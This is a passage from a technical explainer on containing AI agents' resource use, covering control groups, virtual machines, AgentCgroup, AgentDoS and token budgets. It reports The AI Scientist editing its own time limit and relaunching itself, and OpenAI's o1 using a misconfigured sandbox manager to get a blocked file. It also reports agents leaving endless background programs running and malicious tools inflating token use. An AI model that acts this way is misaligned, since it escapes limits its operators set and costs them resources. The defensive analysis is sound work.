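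A limit inside the program can still be useful alongside one outside it. If an experiment stops itself after 110 minutes, it has time to save its results before an outside timer ends it at 120. If the program changes its own limit to four hours, the outside timer still ends it at 120 minutes, but it loses the chance to stop cleanly. Telescript agents could similarly restrict themselves to 90% of their budget, which left them enough to stop cleanly.

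### How control groups work

Linux control groups, or cgroups, let the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforce limits on a set of processes. In the current version, the groups form a tree of directories, usually under /sys/fs/cgroup. Each process belongs to one group, and any process it starts joins the same group, so an agent cannot get more resources by launching copies of itself. Telescript prevented this by dividing an agent's budget among its copies, whereas Linux counts the whole group's use together. A group's limit also covers the combined use of its subgroups, so a subgroup can have a stricter limit but cannot use more than its parent group is allowed.

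An administrator sets the limits by writing numbers to files in the group's directory:

- **cpu.max** limits processor time per period. The setting "50000 100000" allows 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000, or half of one processor. A group that uses up its time has to wait for the next period. As with any rate limit, a program can run at half speed forever.
- **memory.max** limits memory. If the group reaches it and the kernel cannot free enough memory, for instance by discarding cached files, the kernel kills a process in the group. A softer setting, memory.high, slows the group down and makes the kernel reclaim memory more aggressively.
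- **pids.max** limits the number of processes and threads. When the group reaches it, any attempt to start another fails with an error, but those already running continue. Because threads count too, a few ordinary numerical programs can use up a limit of 100 on a large machine.

By default, only the administrator account, root, can write to these files. An administrator can let another user create subgroups and divide resources among them, but the administrator still controls the limits on the whole branch, so an agent with this permission cannot increase its total allotment.

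The protection fails if the agent runs as root and can reach the files, because it can then raise its limits or move itself to another group. Control over the software that creates containers is nearly as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten recounts a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve a protected file. The testers had mistakenly made the file inaccessible, but the model reached a misconfigured part of the system that managed the sandboxes and created a sandbox containing the files it needed. An agent with such access might also be able to create a container with no resource limits.

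### Limits for the three failures

Control groups could have contained only part of what went wrong with The AI Scientist:

| What the program did | Suitable limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kept relaunching itself | pids.max | New processes fail to start |
| Saved nearly a terabyte of checkpoints | Disk quota or fixed-size volume | Further writes fail |
| Tried to lengthen its time limit | Timer outside the experiment | A supervising program ends the whole group |

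The process limit stops the number of copies from growing, but the existing copies keep running and using memory. The outside timer then has to end all of them, because the copies could continue if it stopped only the original process. Linux provides a file called cgroup.kill that lets a supervising program kill every process in a group at once.

Storage needs a separate control, because cgroups do not cap disk space. Their io.max file can limit how fast a group reads and writes, but this limits the total written only if something also limits the time. At 10 MB per second, one attempt at an experiment can write at most 72 GB in two hours. But The AI Scientist could make up to five attempts at each of five experiments. If nearly all 25 attempts ran for the full two hours and nobody deleted their files, they could fill about 1.8 TB for a single idea. A 100 GB disk quota would cap the space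 used by all the attempts together.

With these limits in place, the motive behind the edits would have mattered much less. Someone would still have had to choose the value of each limit, and none controls what an agent does with the resources it is allowed.

### Virtual machines and fuel

A process in a control group shares its kernel with every other program on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let the process escape its limits. A virtual machine provides stronger separation. It behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, and the operator sets its memory, number of processors and disk size from outside. Even an agent with root access inside the virtual machine cannot normally exceed these limits. The fixed disk size also caps storage, which control groups cannot do. However, each virtual machine uses memory to run its own operating system and takes time to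 start it.

WebAssembly, a compact code format that can run inside other software, allows more precise limits on computation. Some programs that run WebAssembly give the code a supply of "fuel", deduct some for each instruction, and stop the code when the fuel runs out. Fuel works much like Telescript's teleclicks and, like Aroma's bytecode counts, does not depend on the computer's speed. But code uses no fuel while it waits, so an operator who wants to limit elapsed time still needs a timer.

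### Later versions of The AI Scientist

The code that Sakana AI released in 2024 already had the clearest improvement, a time limit set in the harness. Later versions of the system gave the model more freedom. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a human-written template, so the model writes the whole experiment and the system immediately runs it. The new version also tries several experiments in parallel and develops the most promising ones.

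The AI Scientist still has time limits. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, limit each experiment to 7,200 seconds (two hours) in the version with templates and one hour in the newer version without them. These limits apply to individual experiments, so 30 one-hour experiments could still use 30 hours of running time. The last two of the newer version's four research stages also end when they have used up their computing budget, which restricts the total.

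Yamada and colleagues also made the system suggest more complex experiments when those in the main research stage finish much sooner than the allotted time. This may improve the research, since short experiments can be too simple to show much. But it also tends to lengthen normal experiments, which makes it harder to recognize a faulty one by its running time. The developers also have a reason to raise the limits, because their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from larger searches.

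### Current software for running agents

Some newer software is designed from the start so that an agent cannot change its own limits. Rivet's *Resource Limits* describes agentOS, which runs agents in virtual machines and caps their processes, open files, network connections, memory and storage. The operator who creates a virtual machine can raise its caps, but code running inside it cannot. If the code tries to start too many processes or store too much data, it gets an error. The system also logs a warning at about 80% of a cap, so the operator can act before anything fails.

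AgentOS could have contained all three of The AI Scientist's failures, since it also stops Python programs after five minutes by default. But JavaScript programs get 30 seconds of active processor time and no default limit on elapsed time, so a program that mostly waits can run indefinitely unless the operator sets an elapsed-time limit. WebAssembly programs have no default fuel limit. The caps apply to each virtual machine separately, so an operator running many of them also needs an aggregate limit.

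Some of agentOS's error messages include the name of the setting that would raise the exhausted limit. This helps an operator, but a coding agent that reads the message may try to change the setting, much as The AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit. That attempt fails inside the virtual machine, but if the operator has given the agent write access to the project that contains the agentOS configuration, the agent could raise the limit for the next virtual machine.

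The developers of VelaClaw, a program for running autonomous AI agents, acknowledge in a planning document for version 0.3.0 that it allows 20 actions an hour but does not cap computing resources. A runaway agent could use up the memory, keep the processor fully occupied or fill the disk. The limit on actions does little to prevent this, because a single action can start a command that runs all day.

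The developers recommend using control groups to limit an agent to 512 MB of memory, one processor's worth of computing time, 100 processes and threads, and 10 MB per second of disk traffic. These settings would still let an agent write 864 GB a day. They also propose a separate 500 MB cap on temporary storage, which an agent writing at 10 MB per second would reach in 50 seconds.

VelaClaw's developers expect control groups to have the greatest effect but rank them below an easier measure, in which the program tracks its own memory use and shuts itself down if it uses too much. That could catch a memory leak in VelaClaw itself. But the commands an agent launches run as separate processes, so the count would not include their memory, and one of them could still use up the computer's memory.

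## AgentCgroup: how much memory and CPU coding agents use

VelaClaw's developers proposed capping each agent at 512 MB of memory. To be useful, a cap must be lower than the use that does damage but higher than what legitimate work needs. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code needs. It needed little most of the time but a great deal in bursts of a second or two, so almost any single limit would be too low during the bursts or too high the rest of the time. They designed a system that gives each command its own limit instead.

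### What the agents used

Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and ran it in containers with no resource limits. They recorded processor and memory use once a second. The agent worked on 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. GLM ran on the test machine and Haiku in the cloud, so differences in processor use could come from the model or from where it ran, although according to eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup* (2026), a blog post about the project, comparing the models on the same tasks isolates the effect of the model.

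The agent program itself took about 185 MB. The commands it ran added bursts that raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. How much a command needed depended on what it did:

| Activity | Memory |
|---|---|
| Looking through files | 4.5 MB on average |
| Git operations (managing versions of the code) | 13.5 MB on average |
| Installing packages | About 233 MB at the 95th percentile |
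| Running tests | 518 MB (Haiku) or 234 MB (GLM) at the 95th percentile |

A cap of 512 MB would have left Claude Code about 330 MB for each command, so some ordinary test runs would have failed.

The most extreme task, on a medical imaging library called pydicom, peaked at 4,060 MB of memory and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with ratios of two or three for typical cloud services, but comparing their most extreme task with typical services exaggerates how unusual coding agents are. Sampling once a second can also miss the top of a burst that lasts only a second or two, so the true peaks may have been higher, and an operator who sets a cap from such samples should leave a margin.

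Processor use was low, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 GB of memory for each agent, a machine with 128 GB has room for 32 to 64 agents. These would use less than 36% of its 24 cores, so memory runs out long before processing power. Processor use was also low in production. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. About 90% of these sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them.

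Resource use on past tasks was a poor guide to what a new task would need. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and neither the number of exchanges with the model nor the amount of text it produced predicted it well. Running time varied even between runs of the same task. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and each produced a different solution. A five-minute limit would have stopped the first run and let the other two finish.

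Repeated commands are not a clear warning sign either. In 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Zheng and colleagues call these retry loops, but their definition counts only calls to the command line, so the agent may have edited the code between tests, as a human programmer would. A limit of three identical commands would therefore stop most working agents. The loops also gradually increased memory use, by up to 502 MB, so a cap high enough for the first test might be too low for the fifth.

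### A hard limit at the peak or at the average

For the pydicom task, setting Linux's hard memory limit, memory.max, to 4,100 MB would have let the agent finish. But Zheng and colleagues report that demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time, so the limit would have been far above what the agent normally used, and a faulty program could have held 4 GB for hours without being stopped. A limit of 300 MB, a little above the average, would have stopped such a program early, but it would also have killed a working agent at its first large test.

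Killing an agent wastes the time spent starting it and its container, which was 31% to 48% of total task time in AgentCgroup's measurements. The agent also loses the conversation in which it worked out what was wrong with the code, and a second attempt may follow a different path.

Zheng and colleagues say that setting the limit at the peak wastes over 90% of the memory. This is true only if the operator reserves the full amount for each agent. A cap by itself reserves nothing, so other programs can use whatever the agent leaves free. In a made-up example, an operator runs 64 agents on a 128 GB machine and caps each at 4 GB. The caps add up to 256 GB, but the agents together need only about 12 GB between bursts. The machine runs out of memory only if about 31 agents peak at once. If each agent peaks 2% of the time, independently of the others, an average of 1.3 agents peak at any moment.

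The assumption that agents' memory use peaks independently can fail. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, submitted many copies of the same job together so that their memory peaks coincided. Without controls, large numbers of them ran out of memory. Agents following the same malicious instruction could deliberately time their peaks to coincide while each stayed under its own cap. A combined limit of, say, 110 GB for all 64 agents would protect the rest of the machine, though the kernel would still have to kill some of them.

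### The soft limit

Linux's soft limit, memory.high, slows a group of processes and reclaims its memory but never kills a process, and in extreme conditions the group can keep growing past the limit. Linux's developers recommend it for cases where another program watches the group and relieves the memory pressure, since the soft limit, like a rate limit, gives somebody time to act.

A single soft memory limit per container still suits a coding agent poorly. A 400 MB limit would not restrain a Git command that normally needs 13.5 MB but malfunctions and uses 150 MB, because the container's total would be only about 335 MB. It would, however, slow a legitimate test run that needs 518 MB. The kernel also does not distinguish the agent program from the commands it starts, so it may take memory from the agent program and slow that down too.

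### A limit for each command

AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, places each agent in a control group and gives every command a temporary group inside it. A small program called a wrapper intercepts the command, creates the group, moves the command into it, records its peak memory use and deletes the group when the command ends. The agent's software needs no changes. The operator can set different limits for a file search and a test run, while the agent's own group still caps the total. If a command reaches its group's hard limit, the kernel can kill that command and leave the agent and its conversation intact, so the hard limit does much less damage.

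Small programs that an administrator loads into the kernel determine when to slow a command. They first delay the command's requests for memory and, if the pressure continues, freeze the command. Zheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitoring program, which needs tens of milliseconds to respond, would act only after a burst had passed or the kernel had already intervened. But they measured bursts lasting one or two seconds, so this claim is too strong.

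The slower the response, the more memory the command can take. At 3 GB per second, the fastest growth they measured, a command takes 150 MB in 50 milliseconds and 3 GB in one second. An operator can therefore use a slower monitor by keeping more memory in reserve. TenonAgent's monitor ran outside the kernel and checked every 100 milliseconds. It worked well with an emergency reserve of 12.5% of the machine's memory, but when Zhang and colleagues cut the reserve to 5% and left little room for earlier warnings, some agents ran out of memory before the controls took effect.

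AgentCgroup also lets the agent state what it expects to need. Before running a command, the agent can set a variable to "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file, and the wrapper chooses a soft limit accordingly. If the kernel kills the command or slows it too much, the wrapper adds a plain English message to the command's error output that gives the command's peak memory use and suggests a smaller task. A language model can act on this message, for instance by running one test file instead of the whole suite, whereas most ordinary programs could only fail or try again.

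### How well it worked

Zheng and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying the recorded memory use of three agent runs at 50 times the original speed. They gave one run high priority and no soft limit. The other two, copies of a single recording, had low priority and a soft limit of 400 MB each. The three runs' memory peaks totaled about 1,233 MB.

With 1,100 MB available, ordinary Linux killed one of the low-priority processes. AgentCgroup delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and all three processes finished. The high-priority process took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 MB available, the slowest 5% of the high-priority process's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds under AgentCgroup, compared with 71 under ordinary Linux.

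The paper reports that survival rose from 66% to 100%, a difference of one process out of three. The 29% refers to individual requests for memory, and the total running time improved by only 1.1%. The peaks were also just over 400 MB, about a tenth of the largest in the measurements. Most importantly, the evaluation used recordings instead of live agents, so it did not test the most novel part of the design, in which agents declare their needs and read error messages.

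Zheng and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and acknowledge that they measured one agent program on one set of tasks. According to os-for-agent's *agentcgroup slides*, the prototype needs a modified Linux kernel, and the agent and its tools ran on the same machine.

### Later tests by competing systems

In November 2026, two research groups compared AgentCgroup with their own competing systems. Zhang and colleagues ran a batch of scientific data-analysis tasks on a machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. With no controls, the batch took 43.4 minutes, including repeated attempts after crashes. AgentCgroup prevented the crashes, but the batch took 293.4 minutes. With the group's own system, TenonAgent, it took 7.9 minutes.

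Zhang and colleagues blame the soft limit. Their version of AgentCgroup sorted tasks into high and low memory use in advance and fixed the limit for the low group at 400 MB. When a command in that group legitimately needed more, the kernel kept trying to reclaim memory the command was still using, and it almost stopped. Raising the limit prevented the stalls, but the crashes returned. Zheng and colleagues had also used 400 MB, but for recordings that peaked at 406 MB. The result is strong evidence against a fixed soft limit that is unsuited to the work. It is weaker evidence against choosing a limit for each command, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

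The other comparison, in *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that measure how fast programs run. If a shared machine slows such a measurement, the agent may discard a good program because it looked slow. AgentCgroup performed about as well as letting more agents onto the machine than it could fully serve. Depending on the workload, between 52% and 84% of commands ran within 10% of their normal time. This version of AgentCgroup was also incomplete, since it could not create a group for each command and used a fixed rule in place of the agent's response to being slowed.

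TideSand delays a command before it starts instead of slowing it down while it runs. It holds back the model's reply, which contains the command, until the machine has enough free resources. The command then runs at full speed. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. The same method could help with safety, because a command that has not started has done no harm and left no transaction half finished. An operator could also inspect the command during the wait.

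TenonAgent weakens one argument against killing agents, which is that their work is lost. It keeps the conversation outside the sandbox and the files in permanent storage, so it can remove an idle sandbox and rebuild it later. In live runs, this was possible after 93.4% of steps in software tasks and every step in scientific tasks. The sandbox can be removed only between commands, but an operator of such a system can shut down a suspicious agent at the end of a step without losing its work.

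### Fair sharing and safety

Zheng and colleagues built AgentCgroup to share machines among agents whose operators want them to succeed. A hijacked agent may falsely declare "memory:high" before every command. If the operator has capped the agent's whole group at 2 GB, the agent still gets at most 2 GB. Without that outer cap, the agent would in effect choose its own limit. The outer cap also still limits an agent that finds a way to start programs without the wrapper.

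Telescript agents also declared their needs, but those declarations were binding, and an agent that asked for too little risked destruction. AgentCgroup's declarations are only advice. An honest agent whose command was slow may learn to declare "high" every time, so that the declarations no longer help the system tell commands apart. The operator can reduce this problem by working out the class from the command itself, as Li and colleagues did in their version, although an agent could hide a demanding program behind a harmless-looking command. If agents could choose their own class, a dishonest one could also take resources from its neighbours, because commands in the high class of that version got three times the processor weight of those in the low class, as well as protection for their memory.

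DeepSeek's platform applies an outer limit on a larger scale. Agents can create projects within a project and pass on part of its quota, but no inner project can exceed the limits of the one that contains it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) generalizes the idea by treating every request from a model as a proposal, which separate software with fixed rules would check against budgets and rate limits before carrying it out. The paper describes a design but no working system, so it provides no evidence about the overhead of these checks or how often they would block legitimate work.

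Freezing a command, as Aroma did, preserves its work for inspection but leaves its memory in use. A hostile program that has taken 4 GB still occupies most of it after the kernel freezes the program, so the operator also needs a hard memory limit or a way to move the memory to disk, as DeepSeek does when it pauses containers.

An attack is also hard to recognize in its first second. The virus throttle could stop worms quickly because they contacted new machines far faster than ordinary programs, but a legitimate test run can take up memory about as fast as a program written to exhaust it. The clearest difference is how long each one holds the memory. An operator could, for example, end any command that stays above 1 GB for more than ten seconds. This rule would have allowed most of the bursts in these measurements, but it would stop a data-analysis command that has to keep a large dataset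 in memory.

A memory cap can only limit harm that uses a lot of memory, and an agent may need only an ordinary Git command to delete a project's files or publish a secret. An agent may also exhaust a resource that nobody has capped. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent ran "yes", a standard command that prints the same line repeatedly until stopped. The command uses almost no memory, but the platform saved all output for users to collect later, and Huang and colleagues report that the saved text grew to tens of gigabytes. A limit on the output saved from each command would have prevented this.

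## AgentDoS: limits that miss what accumulates

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Luo, Dai and colleagues searched 20 widely used open-source AI agents for flaws like the uncapped output on DeepSeek's platform. They found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents. Each flaw let somebody with ordinary access to the agent's web service use up its memory or disk until it stopped responding, a failure known as denial of service. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI, had received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, by the time the paper appeared.

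Some of these agents already had limits, but the limits failed because their counters reset while the data they were meant to control stayed on disk.

### Three lifetimes

Luo and colleagues read the agents' code and documentation to find out when each agent releases the memory and disk space it uses. Some data lasts for one exchange, meaning a user's request and the agent's reply. Some lasts for a session, which may contain many exchanges. The rest stays until somebody deletes it by hand. The table shows how many places in the code stored each kind of data in a potentially unsafe way, and how many of the 36 flaws involved it:

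| When the agent releases the data | Places in the code | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| After one exchange | 1,566 | 17 |
| At the end of the session | 286 | 5 |
| Never | 173 | 14 |

About one in 12 of the places where an agent never released data was a flaw, compared with one in 92 of those where it released the data after the exchange. All 14 flaws in the first group involved disk space, which makes them harder to recover from, because restarting an agent clears its memory but not its files.

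Developers told Luo and colleagues that they kept so much data because they could not predict what an agent would need later, but this explains only part of the storage. In the five best-known agents, 62% of the places that stored data permanently did so for the developers' own purposes, such as logging what the agent had done. The other 38% belonged to tools that downloaded files for the agent to read. An operator can cap the logs or delete old ones without interrupting anyone's task.

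### How the test tool worked

The group's tool, AgentDoS, searches an agent's source code for places that store data and works out when the agent releases that data. It then discards the places that a user's request cannot influence and those that already check the size of the data.

A language model then writes requests in plain English that should lead the agent to one of the remaining places. AgentDoS runs each request, measures how much memory or disk space the agent used, and has the model rewrite the most promising requests. If the agent keeps the data for a session, AgentDoS sends the next request in the same session. Otherwise it starts a new one. It reports a flaw when the agent stops responding while running the targeted code. The researchers checked every report by hand.

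The agents ran in containers with the minimum hardware their developers specified, or 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk if the developers specified none. AgentDoS had 20 minutes for each place in the code. A larger disk would have taken longer to fill, so the same test on better hardware might have found fewer flaws even though the code was no safer.

The containers' outer caps kept a runaway agent from taking over the test machine, but the agent itself still stopped working. When many people share one agent, a single user can use up all the resources the cap allows.

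### What the 94.7% measures

Luo and colleagues report that all 36 of AgentDoS's reports were genuine (100% precision) and that it found 36 of 38 known flaws (94.7% recall). No complete list of the flaws in these agents existed, so the researchers compiled one from the 36 that AgentDoS found, three that an earlier tool, AgentFuzz, found (all among the 36), and two that they found themselves by examining 103 places AgentDoS had not reported.

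The 103 places were a random sample of about 5%. If the other 95% contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed around 40 flaws, and its recall is closer to 50%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the number missed could plausibly be from 5 to 135. Even if AgentDoS missed only 5, its recall would be about 88%. The 94.7% figure is therefore useful for comparing AgentDoS with AgentFuzz, which scored 7.9% on the same list, but it probably overstates the share of an agent's flaws that AgentDoS will find.

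The researchers also classed two places in the sample as safe in practice because an attack would take too long. In the agent RAGFlow, for example, one place stored only the model's replies, at about 2 KB each, and exhausting the resource would have taken more than 24 hours. Slow growth gives an operator time to act, but it is safe only if somebody checks the agent or clears the data before the resource runs out.

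### A full disk with every limit respected

One of the flaws was in an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. It had a 30-second timeout on downloads, which Luo and colleagues estimate would limit each file to about 300 MB. Their simplified version of the code also refused further requests after about ten exchanges in a session.

With one download per exchange, a session can therefore leave about 3 GB on the disk. When the user starts a new session, the exchange count resets but the earlier files remain, so a 10 GB disk fills up during the fourth session. This takes about 17 minutes at 10 MB per second, the speed implied by the 300 MB estimate. Each download stays within the time limit and each session stays within the limit on exchanges, but there is no limit on the total size of the files.

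The 300 MB figure is also uncertain, because a timeout limits time, not size. On a connection ten times as fast, the same 30 seconds would allow 3 GB. The simplified code uses Python's requests library, where a timeout only limits how long the program waits for more data, so a steady download can run longer than 30 seconds. To limit a download's size, an operator should count its bytes.

### Matching the limit to the lifetime

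Suppose a limit allows an amount q in each period of length P, and the agent keeps what it stores for a time L. If L is much longer than P, the agent can hold about

q × L / P

at once. In the example, q is 3 GB and P is about five minutes, the time needed for ten downloads. If the agent deleted each file after an hour, it could hold about 36 GB. If it deleted them after a day, it could hold 864 GB. If it never deletes them, L has no end and neither does the total.

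A limit must therefore cover the same period as the resource it protects. An operator can delete files when the session ends, so that they last no longer than the session's limit, or keep a count that continues from one session to the next. A disk quota uses a continuing count, which goes up when the agent stores something and down only when the agent deletes it. The lifetime limits that Pandey and colleagues proposed for mobile programs also use one count across separate visits.

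A count that the agent checks between exchanges also comes too late to limit data that lasts only one exchange. One popular agent loaded every web page named in a request into memory, including repeated copies of the same page. It would have released the memory when it finished the request, but a large enough request exhausted the memory first. Preventing this requires a cap that applies while the agent is working on the request.

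A language model can read only a certain amount of text at once, and this limit, though it exists for another reason, usually stops a conversation from growing forever. One place in the researchers' sample of 103 was safe only because of this limit. But another agent kept each session's history in memory and, by default, did not send it to the model, so the limit did not apply and the history could keep growing. A developer who relies on the model's limit can lose the protection by changing a setting or switching to a model that reads more text.

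Matching the lifetime is not enough if many people use the agent at the same time. Even if the agent deletes all its files at the end of each session, a hundred simultaneous sessions using 3 GB each would need 300 GB. The operator also needs a limit on total disk use across all sessions.

### Room for legitimate work

Luo and colleagues caution that strict limits can stop an agent from doing its job. An agent writing a literature review may need to download many papers, and a low cap would leave the review incomplete. The agent chooses its own steps, so its developers cannot easily work out the right limit in advance.

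AutoGPT's developers responded to one flaw by limiting each download to 100 MB and each run's folder to 1 GB, and by deleting the folder when the task ends. The folder can hold about 200 papers if they average 5 MB each, but an agent that needs a 150 MB dataset will fail. All seven flaws in AutoGPT involved resources that it released after one exchange, so the size caps probably help more than the deletion.

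Luo and colleagues consider these repairs effective but do not report testing the repaired version. The limits apply to each run separately, so ten simultaneous runs could still fill a 10 GB disk. Deletion can also miss files. SuperAGI normally emptied its working folder after each session, but a carefully chosen file name could make it save a download elsewhere, where it would remain. This was one of the two flaws the researchers found by hand. An operating-system quota on the whole disk would still count such a file.

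The researchers also recommend storing only one copy of identical data and watching for unusual growth. If an operator sees such growth, the agent can stop storing new data for a while but keep answering questions that don't require storage. This does less damage than shutting the agent down.

Finding out who caused the growth is harder. Downloading a file and summarizing it is a normal request, so a filter may find nothing malicious in it. The last entry in the error log may also come from an innocent user whose request failed because the disk was almost full. The agent's operator should therefore record how much data each user's requests have left on the disk.

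### Tasks without an end

AgentDoS sends requests designed to exhaust an agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents given more ordinary requests. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to e-mail, chat and a computer's command line. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage and could execute any command.

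One researcher tried four times to get agents into an endless loop. In the first attempt, an agent called Ash had to keep checking for changed files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In another, Ash had to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring. It started two background programs with no end condition and said the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly warned that this would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

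In the third attempt, the researcher had Ash and another agent, Flux, compare their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but ended the conversation after about six minutes. In the last attempt, the researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 model tokens in that time. They also began designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for.

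This is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves, since the researcher had told them to keep replying. The exchange also cost little. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents, though the bill would be higher if that count leaves out earlier messages the agents reread before each reply. It is more worrying that the agents did not ask when the task should end. A rate limit loose enough for normal conversation would not have affected an exchange this slow. A cap on the number of replies would have ended it, and so would an expiry date like the maximum lifetime in a Telescript permit.

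Like AgentDoS's files, the background programs outlast the conversation that created them. A cap on the number of processes would not have stopped two small programs. An operator could instead make every background task expire after a day unless somebody renews it.

Human supervision was unreliable too. The experiment grew out of an incident in which the agents' owner panicked and shut Flux down, thinking the agents were stuck in a loop. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

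In another test, a researcher asked two agents she did not own to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the agents' owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The agents did not warn him that storage use was growing.

The attachments totalled little more than 100 MB, about 0.5% of one agent's 20 GB disk, so the mail system evidently ran out of room long before the virtual machine would have. Anyone can flood a mailbox, with or without an agent. The memory files are more specific to agents, but Shapira and colleagues don't report how large these files became, and the test did not show that they could fill the disk. The researchers attribute the behaviour to agents having no concept of their own resource limits, but a quota on each correspondent's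 file would work even if the agent never developed that concept.

### A cap on each reply leaves the chain open

Money is the clearest example of a resource that can't be recovered once spent. An operator who pays for a language model by the token can cap the length of each reply, but the agent may need many replies for one task, and the cap applies to each reply separately. If a reply can have at most M tokens and the task takes n replies, the total can reach n × M tokens.

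In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a malicious tool could exploit this. Agents often rely on tools that other people run, such as a search service or a currency converter. A malicious tool can prolong its exchange with the agent, so that the agent makes more calls and writes far more text than the task requires. The tool can still return the right result, which leaves the user little reason to suspect anything.

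The researchers capped each reply at 16,384 tokens and tested six language models on two collections of tasks, each of which needed only one tool. Normally, the models averaged between 87 and 1,298 tokens per task. With the dishonest tools, they averaged between 57,000 and 90,000, an increase of 65 to 658 times depending on the model and the tasks. In 76% to 96% of tasks, the agent went through the long exchange and still completed the task correctly. *OTora*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a related attack that made agents use up to ten times as many tokens on reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy.

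Energy use rose by roughly 100 to 560 times, and other work on the same machine slowed to about half its normal speed. But Luo and colleagues expect such attacks to have little effect on an agent's other users when a large provider hosts the model, because the provider keeps customers' workloads apart. The harm in that case is a higher bill for the operator.

Zhou and colleagues then tried several defences. A filter for unnatural text did not work, because the dishonest tools' messages looked as normal as those of honest ones. Asking the model to check its own behaviour caught less than 3% of cases, and so did two safety models that read the full record of each task. The safety models look for harmful content, which is absent when the answer is correct but took too long to produce.

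Limits on the tokens or tool calls in a whole session bounded resource use but did not prevent the abuse, since the agents tended to use up whatever the limits allowed and most models still completed their tasks. The purpose of a cap is to contain resource use, although Zhou and colleagues present this result as a weakness. How well a cap does this depends on how close it is to normal use. With a cap of 5,000 tokens per task, a model that normally needs 1,298 could use at most about four times its usual amount, while one that normally needs 87 could use about 57 times as much as usual.

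A cap that tight would also stop many longer tasks. The experiments used a simulated agent and tools that returned placeholder results, so they are a poor guide to how much a real agent needs when it combines several tools over an hour. An operator would have to measure normal use for each kind of task and base the budget for the whole run on those measurements.

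## Agent Contracts: budgets of tokens, calls and money

The cost of a task grows faster than the number of actions an AI agent takes. Before each action, the agent must reread its task and everything that has happened since, as Smith explains in *DigDig* (2026), published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. If each action adds 1,000 tokens to this record, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten actions and about 5 million over a hundred. Operators can set a budget for the whole task in model tokens, tool calls, minutes or dollars.

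Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose writing these budgets into a formal contract for each agent.

### The parts of a contract

A contract has seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

| Part | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| I | The input the agent will receive |
| O | The output it has to produce, with a minimum quality |
| S | The tools and skills it may use |
| R | A budget for each resource |
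| T | The starting time and maximum duration |
| Φ | The conditions that count as success |
| Ψ | The events that end the contract |

S is a form of access control, while R and T are resource limits. Like the duties in KAoS, Φ is an obligation, which a monitor can check but not enforce.

Ye and Tan give sample budgets of 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, 10 web searches, 300 seconds of computing time and $5 of outside costs. A contract starts as a draft and becomes active when the system sets aside the resources. It ends as "fulfilled" if the agent meets enough of the success conditions, "violated" if any one budget runs out, even if others remain, "expired" if the time runs out, or "terminated" if somebody cancels it.

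The formulas are inconsistent about whether an agent may use its whole budget. One allows it, but under another the contract is violated once nothing is left. Under the second formula, an agent allowed ten searches would have to stop before it could use the results of the tenth. A developer would do better to end the contract when the agent attempts an eleventh.

A monitor outside the agent adds up its resource use after every action and halts it when a budget runs out. The agent also receives updates on its remaining budget, so that it can write a shorter answer or skip a search. These updates are only a soft limit, because models often exceed a tight budget even when they are told what it is. Ye and Tan acknowledge that the monitor receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but cannot interrupt one that is using too many tokens.

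### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent can delegate work by giving each sub-agent a smaller contract. Under Ye and Tan's conservation rule, the agents' combined use of each resource must stay within the parent's budget B:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Telescript divided allowances similarly, but its shares were fixed. *Agent Contracts* adds a reserve, typically 10% to 15% of the budget, and a shared pool for the unused budget of agents that have finished.

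Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens for a market report. It keeps 10,000 in reserve and divides the rest among a researcher, an analyst and a writer in the ratio 3:2:1, according to how hard it expects their work to be. They work one after another:

| Agent | Initial budget | Tokens used | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 45,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Analyst | 30,000 | 42,000 | 13,000 |
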